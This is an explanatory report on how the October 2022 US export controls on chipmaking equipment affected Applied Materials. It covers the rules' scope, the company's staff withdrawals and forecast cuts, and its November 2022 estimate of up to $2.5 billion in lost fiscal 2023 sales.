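# Applied Materials' response to the October 2022 US export controls on chipmaking equipment

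## The October 2022 rules and why they reached Applied Materials

Applied Materials, founded in 1967 and based in Santa Clara, California, makes the machines that other companies use to make chips. It reported sales of $25.8 billion for fiscal 2022 in its annual report to US regulators, *Form 10-K* (2022). On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, restricted the sale of chipmaking equipment to factories in China that make advanced chips, along with much of the support that keeps such equipment running. China was Applied's largest market at the time. The company later estimated that the rules could reduce its fiscal 2023 sales by up to $2.5 billion.

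### Applied's tools and its China business

A fab, or factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, builds each chip in layers. Deposition tools add the layers, and Applied sells several kinds. Physical vapor deposition lays down metal films. In chemical vapor deposition, gases react on the wafer's surface and leave a thin solid film. Atomic layer deposition grows ultra-thin films that coat nanometer-sized structures evenly, and electrochemical deposition plates metal onto the wafer from a liquid. Etch tools remove material in chosen places. Ion implanters shoot charged atoms into the silicon to change its electrical properties, a key step in forming transistors. A wafer goes through etching and implanting many times before its chips are complete.

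These machines need constant upkeep after the sale. Plasma and reactive gases wear out the parts inside a process chamber and leave residue on its walls, and a small drift in temperature or pressure can ruin wafers. Chipmakers therefore buy spare parts, upgrades and maintenance for as long as a tool runs, often under long-term agreements. Applied Materials' separate segment for this business, Applied Global Services, brought in $5.5 billion in fiscal 2022, or 22% of sales. Its engineers are stationed near customers' sites and support more than 49,000 installed systems worldwide. A government that cuts off parts and engineers can therefore affect tools that a fab bought years earlier as well as new ones.

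Applied's sales in China fell from $7.54 billion in fiscal 2021, 33% of its total sales, to $7.25 billion in fiscal 2022, or 28%. The company attributed the decline to lower spending on display and chipmaking equipment, partly offset by higher spending on spares and service agreements. The new rules covered the last three weeks of fiscal 2022, which ended on 30 October, and Applied said they had already reduced its China sales below what it expected. Fiscal 2021 is therefore a better baseline for measuring the rules' effect, although it had an extra week.

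Neither figure measures the sales that the rules put at risk. Applied counts sales by the location of the customer's facility, so a tool sent to a Korean company's fab in China appears as a China sale. The totals also include equipment for making display panels and tools for fabs making older chips that the rules didn't target.

### What the government wanted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons for the October 2022 rules in their official text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, improve autonomous military systems, and design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones. It wrote that China was also using AI tools to surveil its citizens. All of these uses depend on advanced chips, so the rules restricted sales to China of the most powerful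 AI chips and of items for supercomputers.

Restricting only chip sales would have left China free to make its own chips, and BIS wrote that a domestic Chinese capacity to produce them would run against US national security interests. The rules therefore also reached Applied Materials, which makes deposition and etch tools and sells no AI chips.

In *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security’s (BIS) rule* (2022), Kendler, the assistant secretary responsible for export administration, described a change of strategy behind the rules. The United States had previously tried to stay some distance ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but it would now try to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Kendler also said that BIS had drawn the rules narrowly to spare ordinary commerce. The rules reflect both aims, since they are very strict about certain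 fabs but leave much of the trade with other fabs alone.

BIS issued the rules as an interim final rule, which means that they took effect before the public could comment. They arrived in stages:

- On 7 October 2022, the controls on chipmaking equipment, both the tools that BIS listed by type and other items bound for advanced fabs.
- On 12 October, the limits on what US persons may do for such fabs.
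- On 21 October, the controls on advanced chips and supercomputers, with tighter terms for 28 organizations already on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organizations to which specified exports need a license.

Goods already on the dock or in transit on 7 October could continue under the old terms if they left before 7 November. Otherwise toolmakers had no period of grace. (BIS revised the equipment controls a year later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).)

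### The tools on the list

BIS classifies goods by export control classification number, or ECCN. The October 2022 rules created a new ECCN for chipmaking tools, 3B090, and required a license to send anything it covers to China, whatever the buyer intended to make. Its heading is "Semiconductor manufacturing equipment", but its eleven entries cover only tools for depositing the metal structures in a chip: the contacts that connect transistors to the wiring, the wiring itself with its barriers and liners, and the metal that sets the voltage at which a transistor switches on.

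That is familiar territory for Applied. The table sets the main steps that BIS named beside the product lines in Applied's annual report.

| Step named in ECCN 3B090 | Applied's corresponding line |
|---|---|
| Electroplating of cobalt | Electrochemical deposition (Raider, Nokota) |
| Chemical vapor deposition of cobalt or tungsten that fills a hole from the bottom up, with no gap larger than 3 nm | Chemical vapor deposition of metal films (Endura, Centura, Producer) |
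| Physical vapor deposition of cobalt, 10 nm thick or less, on top of copper or cobalt wiring | Physical vapor deposition (Endura) |
| Copper wiring made in a vacuum, with a cobalt or ruthenium layer under the copper | Physical vapor deposition, whose uses include the barrier and seed layers for copper |
| Atomic layer deposition of the metal that sets a transistor's threshold voltage, or of gap-free tungsten or cobalt in narrow holes | Atomic layer deposition |
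| Deposition of cobalt, or of a barrier or liner, only on selected areas | Selective processing (Endura, Producer) |

Applied's tools match 3B090 in the process they perform. BIS named no companies or models, and whether a particular Endura system is covered depends on how Applied has configured it. But Kendler described the listed tools as essential for high-end chips and made only in the United States. A list of metal deposition tools chosen on that basis was likely to include some of Applied's products.

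The list does not cover etch and implant tools, which fall under an older category, 3B991. BIS controls that category only for anti-terrorism reasons, so exporters need a license to ship the tools to Iran, Syria or North Korea, but not to China. If BIS had relied on the list alone, Applied could have kept selling most of its catalog to any Chinese fab outside the Entity List.

### Everything else bound for an advanced fab

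BIS did not stop there. Section 744.23 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) requires a license for any item subject to the EAR when the seller knows that it will go into developing or producing chips at a fab in China that makes any of the following:

- logic chips (the kind that compute) with a non-planar transistor architecture, or with a production node of 16/14 nanometers or less;
- DRAM, the chips for fast working memory, with a production node of 18 nanometer half-pitch or less;
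- NAND, the chips for long-term storage, with 128 layers or more.

A node is the industry's label for a generation of manufacturing, and a smaller number means a more advanced one. Half-pitch is half the distance between repeating features. NAND makers add capacity by stacking layers, so the NAND threshold is a minimum, while the node and half-pitch thresholds are maximums. Non-planar transistors either rise from the silicon surface as fins or have a gate that wraps all the way around the channel. Kendler's briefing combined the two logic tests into one, non-planar chips at 16 or 14 nanometers and below, but the legal text joins them with "or", so meeting either is enough.

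"Any item subject to the EAR" covers goods made in the United States, wherever they are now, and some foreign-made goods with US content or technology. It includes software and technical data, and it applies to replacement seals as well as etch tools. Sellers also cannot use the license exceptions that BIS grants elsewhere, such as for replacement parts, because none of them overrides section 744.23. For a company with a large installed base, these restrictions matter at least as much as the list of tools.

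A seller of chipmaking tools, materials, or the related software and technology also needs a license if it does not know what the fab makes. The exporter is responsible for finding out. BIS expected companies to look at public information, market data, the capabilities of the tool and statements from the customer. Kendler gave the example of a buyer who says that equipment designed for restricted chips will be used for unrestricted ones. The seller could not simply take that buyer's word.

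The control's scope therefore depends on what counts as one fab. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) treats each building as a separate facility. If a company makes 14 nm chips in one building and 28 nm chips in another on the same campus, the control covers only the 14 nm building. If both lines share a building, it covers the whole building. It does not cover plants that only assemble, test or package chips. The building-by-building rule helped toolmakers because they could keep supplying the older lines of a customer that also had some advanced production, but they had to know which building each machine was going to.

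### The limits on US persons

A tool made abroad with little US content could fall outside the EAR and still go to an advanced Chinese fab, where American engineers could install or repair it. BIS therefore used Section 744.6 to regulate US persons. From 12 October 2022, they needed a license to ship items not subject to the EAR to a Chinese fab they knew to be over one of the three thresholds, to facilitate such a shipment, or to service such items there. As with goods subject to the EAR, they also needed a license for chipmaking equipment if they did not know what the fab produced. For foreign-made tools that matched the description in 3B090, they needed a license at any fab in China.

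For this purpose, a US person is a US citizen, permanent resident or protected person, such as a refugee, wherever they live; a company organized under US law, including its foreign branches; or anyone in the United States. Applied, a Delaware corporation, is a US person, and so is an American engineer employed by a Chinese chipmaker.

The word "facilitate" caused trouble because, on a cautious reading, it could cover a clerk who booked the freight. Companies had to decide how to read it within days, which helps to explain the reports in October that toolmakers were withdrawing staff from Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first offered guidance on 28 October, sixteen days after the limits took effect, in *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022). In the January 2023 edition, BIS said the control applies to people who authorize a shipment, carry out the delivery, or service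 the equipment, which includes maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing it. It does not cover administrative or clerical work, such as arranging transport or preparing financial documents, or development and production work that is not directly related to providing or servicing specific items for an advanced fab. These exclusions do not apply if there is evidence that the person knew of a violation.

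### Who could get a license

BIS reviewed applications for Chinese-owned fabs under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant could show a good reason for approval. It decided case by case for fabs in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries, including South Korea and Taiwan. In those cases it weighed the level of technology, the fab's customers and its compliance plans. BIS applied the same two standards to listed tools, other items for advanced fabs and the activities of US persons.

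The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that the October 2022 rules would lead to 1,700 more license applications a year, including only 50 for listed tools, 25 for the end-use control on chip production and five for US persons.

### One tool and one engineer

Suppose Applied has sold a US-built etch tool to a Chinese-owned company that makes 128-layer NAND, and plans to send an American engineer to maintain it. Although the tool is not on the 3B090 list, the sale needs a license from 7 October because 128 layers meets the NAND threshold exactly and Applied knows what the fab makes. BIS will probably refuse the license.

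Section 744.23 is the main barrier to the engineer's visit, because the spare parts, software and technical data that the engineer would bring or send for are themselves items bound for an advanced fab. The servicing clause in section 744.6 covers items *not* subject to the EAR, and a US-built etch tool is subject to it. If the tool were foreign-made and outside the EAR, the servicing clause would apply directly, and the engineer would need a license to service it even without supplying any parts. Sending a Chinese colleague, who is not a US person, would solve only part of the problem, because the US-made parts would still need a license and an American manager would need one to authorize a shipment of foreign-made parts.

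Under the October 2022 rules, the same tool and the same engineer would not need a license to go to a fab that makes 28 nm logic chips with planar transistors, regardless of the owner's nationality. A license could still be needed if the building also housed a 14 nm line or if Applied could not establish what the fab makes. It could also be needed if the tool were one of the deposition systems in 3B090, which require a license for any fab in China, or if the owner were on the Entity List, which imposes its own requirements.

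### Authorizations for foreign-owned fabs

Even with case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, a working fab cannot wait for a government decision each time a part wears out. Within days of the announcement, BIS authorized several multinational companies to keep supplying their Chinese fabs for one year without separate licenses. Company statements and press reports identified the recipients as Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, TSMC of Taiwan, and Intel. Each had a plant in China that met a threshold for the restrictions: Samsung's NAND fab in Xi'an, SK Hynix's DRAM fab in Wuxi, TSMC's 16 nm logic fab in Nanjing, and the NAND fab in Dalian that Intel was selling in stages to SK Hynix.

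Asked about the reports, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed only that it had issued authorizations in limited circumstances to allow continued operations, without naming any companies. It explained that a company holding an authorization should give its supplier a copy, and that the two should decide together whether a planned transaction meets the authorization's terms.

TSMC accounted for 20% of Applied's worldwide sales in fiscal 2022, Samsung for 12% and Intel for 10%. Only a fraction of those sales went to China, but the authorizations allowed Applied to keep supplying these customers' advanced fabs there, while Chinese-owned fabs making similar chips faced a presumption of denial.

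## Staff withdrawals, the forecast cut and the market's reaction in October 2022

Applied Materials had almost no time to study the October 2022 rules before they took effect. Until BIS published guidance at the end of the month, each toolmaker had to work out for itself which Chinese fabs it could no longer supply and which employees it had to call back.

### 7 to 11 October: shares fall and KLA stops service

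The Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, fell 6.1% on Friday 7 October as investors reacted to the rules BIS announced that day. Equipment makers led a further decline on Monday. During that day's trading, Applied was down 4.1%, the etching-machine maker Lam Research 6.3% and the inspection-tool maker KLA 3.1%, according to Advisor Perspectives' *US Chipmakers Stocks Join Global Rout as Biden Expands Curbs* (2022). Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, warned clients that nobody knew what China would do in response.

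KLA's first move became public on Tuesday, when Reuters cited an unnamed source who described an e-mail from KLA's legal department to staff in China (BusinessLIVE, 2022). The e-mail told them to stop sales and service to fabs above the rules' thresholds from 11:59 p.m. Chinese time that day, one minute before the day the limits on US persons took effect. The source said KLA would also stop supplying the Chinese plants of Intel and SK Hynix. Both companies announced on Wednesday that they had permission to keep those plants running, so KLA had at first planned to cut off more than it needed to. A source at another foreign toolmaker told Reuters, "We are all overreacting at first", while the lawyers went through every piece of equipment and software.

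### 12 October: engineers leave Yangtze Memory

Yangtze Memory Technologies Co. (YMTC), a state-owned company in Wuhan, is China's most advanced maker of memory chips. It was already mass-producing NAND with 128 layers, the threshold in the rules. On 7 October BIS had also put it on the Unverified List, which names foreign buyers whose use of US goods BIS has been unable to check.

On Wednesday people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Applied, KLA and Lam had started to pull employees from YMTC, or were preparing to, and that the withdrawals would come that week. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* does not make clear which of the three had already acted. The Wall Street Journal had reported part of the story earlier. SupplyChainBrain's summary of that report, *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*, says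 "firms such as" KLA and Lam were withdrawing dozens of technical staff, but does not name Applied. The claim about Applied therefore rests mainly on Bloomberg's anonymous sources. A week later Bloomberg reported without qualification that all three had pulled employees, in a story that BNN Bloomberg (2022) carried.

Applied's own statements are more general. Its press release of 12 October mentions neither staff nor YMTC. On 17 November its chief executive, Gary Dickerson, told investors that the company had complied with the rules, "including suspending shipments and support where required", according to Applied Materials' *Q4 Fiscal 2022 Earnings Call* (2022). That confirms a suspension of support, which would be hard to carry out with engineers still working inside a fab, but Dickerson named no customer. Lam had used nearly the same words on 19 October, as TechNode's *Lam Research could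 lose 30% of revenue due to US chip restrictions* (2022) reported.

Neither Applied nor the press reports said how many of its employees left YMTC, or established whether it withdrew staff from other Chinese fabs. It is also unclear whether everyone left or only the US persons. Bloomberg referred to employees, while Pan, Cao and Qu, in *Tech war*, described Lam and KLA as pulling out US engineers. The Journal said the moves might be temporary, but there is no public account of whether or when Applied's staff returned.

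Bloomberg could not tell whether the companies were reacting to YMTC's place on the Unverified List or to the other restrictions. The new rules alone were a sufficient reason, since they barred even a Chinese engineer from bringing US-made parts to YMTC without a license.

The US management of ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines print patterns onto wafers, instead e-mailed employees in the United States telling them to stop serving, shipping to or supporting any customer in China until it had worked out which fabs the rules covered. The order applied to foreign nationals living in the United States as well as to citizens and green card holders. Koc (2022) reported the e-mail and an ASML spokeswoman confirmed it was genuine, which makes this the best documented of the October withdrawals.

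In its e-mail, KLA stopped all sales and service to certain fabs. ASML's e-mail covered every customer in China but applied only to the company's US employees. ASML could limit its restrictions to those employees because it had engineers and factories outside the United States, and it said on 19 October that it could keep shipping its less advanced machines to China from Europe. It estimated the total indirect effect of the US measures at about 5% of its order backlog. Applied could not limit its restrictions to US employees, because the whole company is a US person.

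### What a memory fab loses without its suppliers' engineers

Deposition tools begin a modern NAND chip by laying down a tall stack of thin films, one after another. Etching tools then cut narrow holes through the whole stack, and the memory cells form along the holes' walls. A film of the wrong thickness or a slightly tilted hole can ruin many cells at once. Each added layer makes it harder to keep the machines within their limits.

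Suppliers' engineers work inside the fab, where they install new tools, maintain existing ones, deal with faults and help fine-tune the manufacturing process. Jeong reports in *Due to Biden's Export Controls... US Semiconductor Equipment Companies Begin Halting Support* that, according to the Journal's sources, both installation and support had stopped at YMTC.

A fab can keep running for a time after these people leave. One of Bloomberg's sources expected YMTC to keep some production lines going on stockpiled components, and Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* reported that the company had spent the previous weeks trying to buy every tool and spare part it could. How much it obtained is unknown. Someone also has to fit the parts and bring the machine back to specification. The article said it was unclear whether YMTC's own engineers could do that with foreign equipment,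 and predicted that the company would cut production sooner or later if they could not.

YMTC's expansion was more exposed than its existing production. The company was preparing to increase output of a new generation of chips, with an estimated 232 layers. That required new tools and process settings, and a fab needs its suppliers most for this work. TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory's Efforts at Tech Catch Up* (2022) cited a Financial Times report that core employees with US citizenship had also resigned from YMTC, and predicted that the company would fall behind its foreign rivals again if the restrictions held.

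The parts problem lasted into 2023, at least for Lam's machines. YMTC was still working with Chinese suppliers that year to develop replacements for crucial components in its Lam equipment, according to South China Morning Post's *Tech war*.

### 12 October, after the close: Applied cuts its forecast

Applied published its first estimate of the damage at 4:05 p.m. in New York on 12 October, five minutes after the stock market closed. Applied Materials (2022) expected the rules to reduce its sales in the quarter ending 30 October by about $400 million, plus or minus $150 million. It said that it was applying for export licenses where it needed them, and it revised its outlook for the quarter as follows:

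| | Earlier outlook | Outlook of 12 October | Change at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net sales | $6.65 billion, ± $400 million | $6.4 billion, ± $250 million | −$250 million |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $1.82 to $2.18 | $1.54 to $1.78 | −$0.34 |

Applied cut the midpoint of its sales forecast by $250 million, from $6.65 billion to $6.4 billion, although the rules would reduce sales by an estimated $400 million. Improvements in its supply chain made up the other $150 million, more than a third of the estimated loss. Parts shortages had held back its output all year, but it was now finishing more tools than it had expected.

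The earnings forecast fell proportionally more than the sales forecast, with its midpoint dropping from $2.00 to $1.66 a share. Applied attributed about $0.23 of the difference to charges related to the rules, mainly for inventory and remanufacturing. The remaining $0.11 is close to the expected effect of lower sales. At a gross margin of 46%, losing $250 million of sales reduces gross profit by $115 million, or roughly $0.12 a share after tax.

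About two thirds of the cut in earnings came from the charges. Applied did not break them down, but they were probably for equipment whose sale was blocked. A toolmaker configures each machine for a particular customer and process, so if the government blocks the sale, the company can pay to rebuild the machine for someone else or write down the value of parts that nobody else wants. Both costs arise soon after the ban and need not recur, whereas the lost sales could continue for years.

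Applied expected the rules to reduce sales by a similar amount in the next quarter, the first of fiscal 2023, even though they covered only the last 24 days of the current quarter and would cover all of the next. The company gave no reason. It may have planned to ship a large share of its Chinese orders in October, or expected to win some licenses and find other buyers over the following months. The estimate for the current quarter was therefore a poor basis for calculating daily or yearly lost sales. It was also somewhat high. The rules reduced sales that quarter by about $280 million, and the inventory charges were lower than Applied had first expected.

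### 13 October and after: the analysts disagree

Applied's shares hardly moved in late trading on Wednesday after the warning. They had already fallen about 14% since 6 October, the day before the export controls were announced, while the Philadelphia semiconductor index had lost 12%, according to the Bloomberg report in AJOT.

Applied's shares dropped to their lowest level since November 2020 on Thursday morning and then recovered. By midday they were up 4.6% at $79.52, according to Schaeffer's *Applied Materials Stock Brushes Off Bear Notes, Sales Warning* (2022). The US stock market as a whole also fell and then recovered that day, so the rebound is weak evidence that investors found Applied's figures reassuring.

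Seven analysts had just lowered their price targets for the company, and Barclays cut its target from $85 to $70. Thirteen analysts still rated the stock a "buy" or better, and five rated it a "hold". Masahiro Wakasugi and Brian Moran of Bloomberg Intelligence wrote on Thursday that the rules could deal a "heavy blow" to Applied and Lam because both sold so much to China. Vivek Arya of Bank of America estimated that equipment vendors could lose up to $7 billion in sales in 2023.

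On 19 October, the rating agency S&P Global left Applied's credit rating unchanged and said that the rules would not have a major effect on total spending on chipmaking equipment in 2023. It argued that toolmakers had more orders than they could fill, so they could give the capacity meant for China to other customers.

Applied's release offers some support for both sides of the argument over whether it could make up the lost sales by selling to other customers. The company was short of supplies, which suggests that other buyers were waiting. But it also expected remanufacturing costs from switching customers. It could not redirect service work in the same way, because a fab in Taiwan cannot use a maintenance contract for equipment in Wuhan.

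Rhodium Group's *Summary of Tech Controls* (2022) independently estimated each toolmaker's losses and put Applied's at between $666 million and $2.4 billion a year. It assumed that Applied would lose a share of its fiscal 2021 China sales of $7.54 billion equal to the share of China's chipmaking capacity at 22 nanometers or below, a looser threshold than the one in the rules. The low figure counts only Chinese-owned fabs, while the high figure also includes foreign-owned ones.

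Applied's forecast loss of $400 million a quarter comes to $1.6 billion a year, more than twice Rhodium's low figure, although that figure should have been closer because BIS had let the main foreign-owned fabs keep buying. The reason appears to be in Rhodium's own data. Chinese-owned fabs in this class had only 8.8% of the country's capacity, but Rhodium expected them to account for 24% of its equipment spending in 2022, because they were expanding and advanced tools cost more. Taking 24% of Applied's China sales gives about $1.8 billion, much closer to the company's forecast. Rhodium's estimate for Lam also looks low. Its upper figure was $1.73 billion, but Lam said on 19 October that it could lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023.

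### How much of the fall in the shares came from the rules

Other bad news for the chip industry came out the same week as the rules. On 6 October AMD (2022), a large designer of processors, warned that its quarterly revenue would be about $5.6 billion instead of the $6.7 billion it had forecast, mainly because the PC market had weakened. Samsung also reported disappointing results. Weak demand for chips hurts toolmakers too, since chipmakers with unsold stock order fewer machines. Friday 7 October was the first full trading day after AMD's warning, so the index's 6.1% fall that day reflects both the new rules and the signs of weak demand. The index had already lost more than a third of its value in 2022 before that day.

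Subtracting the fall in the index from the fall in Applied's shares, to remove the effect of weak demand, leaves only two percentage points. This surely understates the effect of the rules, because they also hurt other companies in the index, including Nvidia, whose AI chips they restricted. By midday on Monday, Nvidia had fallen 11% since Thursday's close and Applied 10%, according to *Chip companies are already slumping* (Carpenter, 2022). Monday's declines isolate the effect of the rules somewhat better, because investors had already had a day to absorb AMD's warning. Applied fell 4.1% that day, and the index fell 1.4%.

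Another estimate starts from the lost sales. At a gross margin of 46%, losing $1.6 billion of sales a year would cost Applied about $740 million of profit, or 9% of its adjusted operating profit for fiscal 2022. If investors thought the loss was permanent and valued the remaining profit as before, the shares should have fallen by about 9%, or by less if investors agreed with S&P that Applied could sell elsewhere. By this rough estimate, the rules explain at most about 9 percentage points of the 14% fall, with the rest due to weak demand or to fears of something worse, such as Chinese retaliation. The market's calm after Applied's warning is consistent with this estimate, since it suggests that investors had already allowed for a loss of about that size.

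An event study would separate these causes more carefully. It estimates how a share normally moves with the market, then measures how far it departs from that pattern around an announcement. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) used this method on US companies whose Chinese customers BIS had added to its export control lists. The suppliers' shares fell by an abnormal 2.5%, which cost the average supplier $857 million in market value. *Collateral Damage*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the paper as the only prominent study to have measured what export controls cost the US chip industry.

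However, Crosignani and colleagues studied the listing of individual customers, while the October 2022 rules cut off a whole class of fabs at once. Their figure is also an average across many kinds of supplier, and there is little reason to expect it to hold for a company that made more than a quarter of its sales in China.

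## The November 2022 estimate of up to $2.5 billion in lost sales

On 17 November 2022, Applied Materials estimated that the October rules could reduce its fiscal 2023 sales by up to $2.5 billion. This was its first estimate for a full year. The rules had cost it about $280 million of sales in the quarter that ended on 30 October, less than the $400 million it had expected. Although the company had cut its forecast five weeks earlier, its sales for the quarter were the highest in its history, at $6.75 billion (Applied Materials, 2022).

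### Why the quarter beat the forecast

The result was $350 million above the $6.4 billion midpoint of the October forecast and about $100 million above the top of its range. C.J. Muse, an analyst at Evercore ISI, asked the first question on the earnings call. He wanted to know what had changed, since it looked as if there "really wasn't much of an impact at all".

Brice Hill, Applied's chief financial officer, gave two reasons for the $350 million surprise, according to the transcript in Applied Materials' *AMAT Q4 2022 Earnings Call* (2022). The export loss was $120 million smaller than the company first estimated. Logistics also went almost perfectly in the last weeks of the quarter, so Applied received more parts, finished more machines and completed more work at customers' sites, which added over $200 million. Together these account for at least $320 million, and more than half of the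 surprise was unrelated to the export rules.

Sales in China still fell, to $1.34 billion from $2.06 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, and from 34% of Applied's total to 20%. The rules account for less than half of that drop. Adding back the $280 million gives $1.62 billion, still 21% below the year-earlier figure. Over the same period, sales in Taiwan rose by $828 million, more than sales in China fell.

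Adjusted earnings were $2.03 a share, $0.25 above the top of October's range. The inventory charges were smaller than expected, but Hill said machines and parts meant for Chinese customers were still the main reason for the quarter's lower gross margin.

### How Applied arrived at $2.5 billion

Hill told Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein that Applied had calculated the estimate by adding up its orders from the customers affected by the rules. The total covered only Chinese-owned companies, because BIS had authorized multinationals' fabs in China to keep buying. Applied called this total the unmitigated impact. It hoped to recover between $500 million and $1 billion of it, leaving $1.5 billion to $2 billion in lost sales.

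| | Estimated loss, fiscal 2023 | Share of fiscal 2022 sales ($25.8 billion) | Share of fiscal 2022 China sales ($7.25 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated | up to $2.5 billion | 9.7% | 34% |
| Net | $1.5 billion to $2 billion | 5.8% to 7.8% | 21% to 28% |

Hill stressed that both estimates cover only business with Chinese customers, and that Applied had not subtracted anything for machines it might redirect to Taiwan or the United States. The company's total sales could therefore fall by much less than $1.5 billion, or even rise.

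An estimate based on existing orders starts from real commitments by named customers, but it can be too high or too low. Because Applied was short of parts, Hill expected the company to need two to four quarters to catch up with demand, so it might not have delivered all of those orders in fiscal 2023 even without the rules. The estimate also leaves out any orders that Chinese customers would have placed later in the year.

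The estimate also covers only one year. In its annual report, published in December, Applied Materials wrote that further export rules issued that month would remove about $989 million from its backlog of orders. The company had not expected to fill these orders within 12 months, so they fall largely outside the $2.5 billion. They made up about a sixth of all the orders it expected to fill after 12 months.

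### How the loss might shrink

Rasgon wanted to know how Applied could get from the unmitigated figure to the net one. If multinationals were already excluded, any licenses would have to be for Chinese companies, and BIS had said it would review those applications under a presumption of denial.

Part of Hill's answer was that some customers might turn out to be eligible. Applied was trying to establish which of them it could seek licenses for, and which it could supply once they had shown that their technology was "within the guidelines". This is fairly plausible, because Applied needed a license even when it did not know what a fab made, so it had to hold back shipments to some that might have been well below the thresholds. If such a customer gave Applied convincing evidence that its production was below them, Applied would need no license for most tools.

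Hill also expected some customers to change their plans to stay below the thresholds. A company that had intended to make 14 nm logic chips could equip its fab for 28 nm chips instead and keep buying most of Applied's tools. It might also have to move any advanced production to a separate building. Lam Research's chief executive, Tim Archer, said in the *LRCX Q1 2023 Earnings Call* (2022) that customers were already working through this problem of mixed-use fabs.

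Rasgon objected that a switch to older technology might only add unneeded capacity for mature chips and displace orders from other chipmakers. Hill disagreed, because he expected customers to use all of the equipment and someone else to meet the original demand for advanced chips.

The recovery of $500 million to $1 billion was a hope, based on a process that had barely begun. Hill did not cite any license that Applied had received or any customer that had changed its plans. Asked when the company would reach the net figure, he replied, "It's hard to say." He called the work "job two", behind increasing output.

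The best early evidence that clarifying the rules could restore some sales comes from KLA. *KLA Said It Got 'Clarification' on US Chip Controls* (Export Compliance Daily, 2023) reported that in April 2023, about six months after the controls were issued, the company said it had "received clarification" from the US government and could resume some shipments it had previously excluded. KLA makes inspection tools, so its experience does not establish how much Applied could recover, but it shows that toolmakers had initially held back some sales that the rules allowed.

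### The first quarter, services and margins

For the quarter ending in January 2023, Applied Materials expected to lose about $490 million in sales before mitigation. In October it had predicted a loss of roughly $400 million for that quarter and the same for the one before. The new figures, $280 million for the earlier quarter and $490 million for the later one, add up to almost the same total. Some of the loss predicted for the earlier quarter may therefore have just moved to the later one, although the company did not say so.

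A loss of $490 million a quarter would total just under $2 billion over four quarters. To reach $2.5 billion, the loss would have to average about $670 million over the remaining three quarters. Either Applied had large Chinese orders due later in the year, or the "up to" figure was a maximum well above the loss it expected.

About $100 million of the first-quarter loss was in services. Applied expected the services segment's sales to fall to $1.33 billion from $1.42 billion the quarter before, which Hill called unusual. The business normally grows as Applied ships more tools, but the company could no longer serve some of its Chinese customers. At that rate, the loss would reach $400 million a year, or 7% of the segment's fiscal 2022 sales.

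Toshiya Hari of Goldman Sachs asked whether services could still grow when memory makers elsewhere were also cutting production. Dickerson, the chief executive, expected growth in 2023. He said the number of tools under comprehensive service agreements had risen 16% in a year, the average agreement ran for 2.6 years, and customers renewed 93% of their agreements. Hill added that the segment had grown even in 2019, when customers were also using their tools less. These figures are good evidence that the rest of the business was stable, but they did not show how the company could replace the lost Chinese contracts.

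Applied also expected the rules to lower its gross margin by up to one percentage point. Hill told Joe Quatrochi of Wells Fargo that the affected customers were generally smaller and therefore more profitable for Applied. He did not say why smaller customers were more profitable, but large chipmakers can usually bargain for lower prices.

Applied did not publish its margin on sales to these customers, but its estimates imply one. If it had lost $2.5 billion of its fiscal 2022 sales and its gross margin had fallen from 46.6% to 45.6%, the lost sales would have carried a margin of about 56%. Applied would have lost $1.4 billion of gross profit, equal to 18% of that year's adjusted operating profit. This is the worst case, since the estimates of lost sales and lower margin were both upper limits, and the calculation assumes that Applied could neither resell the tools nor cut its operating costs.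 Still, it suggests that the potential loss to shareholders was proportionally larger than the loss of sales, which was just under 10%.

### Questions about China's future demand

Atif Malik of Citi asked what would replace China's growth after 2023, saying that spending on chipmaking equipment there had grown three to four times as fast as the world market over the previous five years. Hill answered that most of Applied's business in China was in mature chips, and that he expected this business to keep growing strongly. The affected orders equaled about a third of a year's China sales, which supports his description of the existing business, though those sales also include multinationals' fabs and display equipment.

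Hill also predicted that the demand for advanced chips would not disappear, because multinationals or others would meet it in China or it would move to another country. He offered no evidence for this and did not say how long it would take. Lam's finance chief, Doug Bettinger, assumed that the vast majority of the restricted Chinese spending would drop out of the 2023 market and that other chipmakers would probably not make it up that year. Both views could be right if the shift takes several years, but then it would do little to offset Applied's lost sales in fiscal 2023.

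Timothy Arcuri of UBS said that Chinese companies had been ordering tools well ahead of demand, partly because they feared bans like this one. He asked whether the industry would need to spend less on equipment per dollar of chip sales if China now fell back to older technology. Hill and Dickerson replied that makers of mature chips used to fill their fabs with secondhand tools, but that this supply had run out, so new fabs for mature chips needed more new equipment than before.

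That point was relevant to the cost of building a fab, but it did not address whether Chinese customers were overbuying. If fear of a ban had inflated the orders Applied counted towards the $2.5 billion, the figure overstates the business it would have kept in the long run. Stockpiling could also inflate Applied's unrestricted sales in China, which would make the rules look less costly while it lasted.

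The multinationals' position was also less secure than their absence from the estimate suggested. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley noted that their permission lasted only 12 months and asked whether they would move production out of China. Dickerson said only that they were "not impacted today" and that their plans were up to them. The authorizations ran almost to the end of fiscal 2023, so any sales lost if they expired would have fallen mostly in fiscal 2024 and later, for which Applied gave no estimate.

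### The market's response

Applied's shares rose more than 2% in late trading on 17 November, after closing at $104.45 before the results came out, according to Transport Topics' *Applied Materials Forecast Indicates It's Weathering Slowdown* (2022). The company forecast sales of about $6.7 billion for the next quarter, including the effect of the rules, compared with the average analyst estimate of $6.34 billion.

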